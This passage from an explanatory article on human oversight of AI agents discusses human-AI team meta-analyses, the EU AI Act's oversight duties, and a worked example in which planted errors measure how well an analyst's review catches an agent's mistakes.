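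Results also depended on the type of task. Choosing between set options led to losses (g = −0.27), while open-ended creation led to a small gain that could have been due to chance (g = 0.19). Writing a briefing is closer to open-ended creation, but approving or rejecting a claim in it is closer to choosing between set options.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the exact values may change.

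Most of these experiments measured average performance on short tasks, so they provide little evidence about rare, disastrous mistakes over three hours of work. They are still a reason for supervisors to concentrate on what they know better than the agent, such as what the client will use the briefing for. In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although that comparison was exploratory. When the agent is more reliable, as it may be at copying figures, a reviewer who overrules it on instinct can introduce errors.

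### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

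The article sets no minimum share of errors that the overseers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it.

These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

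### Twenty planted errors

In the invented example, the analyst assumed the one-hour check would catch 80% of serious errors. To test this, a colleague plants 20 errors in the tables for the firm's next ten briefings, with zero to four per table so that the analyst can't stop after finding a set number. The colleague changes only the analyst's copy, while the agent keeps working from the clean table. After each review, the colleague reveals the errors so that none reaches a client. All 20 concern permits or border delays, which the analyst always checks in full.

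The analyst catches eight, a detection rate of 40%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.4 and n = 20, the interval runs from 22% to 61%. The assumed 80% is therefore much too high, at least for errors like these. With the other estimates unchanged, the check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.4 × 120 = 9.6 minutes of the agent's time and takes 20 minutes of the analyst's.

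The analyst can also use the rate to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the analyst found six real errors in the same ten tables. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 in total, so about nine remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 0.4 gives between about four and 21 remaining errors.

The analyst then sorts the planted errors by kind:

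| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A changed figure | 6 | 5 |
| A real sentence that doesn't support the claim | 5 | 2 |
| A figure for a different period or group of firms | 5 | 1 |
| A deleted row | 4 | 0 |

The numbers in each row are small, but the analyst did much better on changed figures than on everything else. If all the errors had been equally easy to find, a result this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time, although the analyst chose that comparison after seeing the results. More stops of the same kind would mostly catch more changed figures, so the analyst keeps the number of stops and changes what happens at the first one:

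1. A program compares the figure in each claim with the figure in its supporting sentence, which frees time for the rest of the check.
2. The analyst reads the supporting sentence first and writes down what it shows before looking at the agent's claim. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.
3. The table gets a column for the period and the firms that each figure covers, next to the one for the day a survey starts counting.
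4. Before opening the table, the analyst picks three documents at random, notes what they contain on permits and borders, and then checks that the table includes it.

Only the fourth change would reveal a deleted row, because the other three start from rows that are still there. It will miss facts in documents the analyst didn't pick, so when a client will use a briefing to make a large investment, a colleague also reads three of those documents.

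The colleague then plants 20 new errors of the same four kinds. If the analyst catches 14 this time, the changes have probably helped, but an improvement at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time if the changes had no effect. The colleague therefore keeps planting a few errors each month, and the analyst uses the measured rate instead of the old 80% to decide where the next agent should stop.
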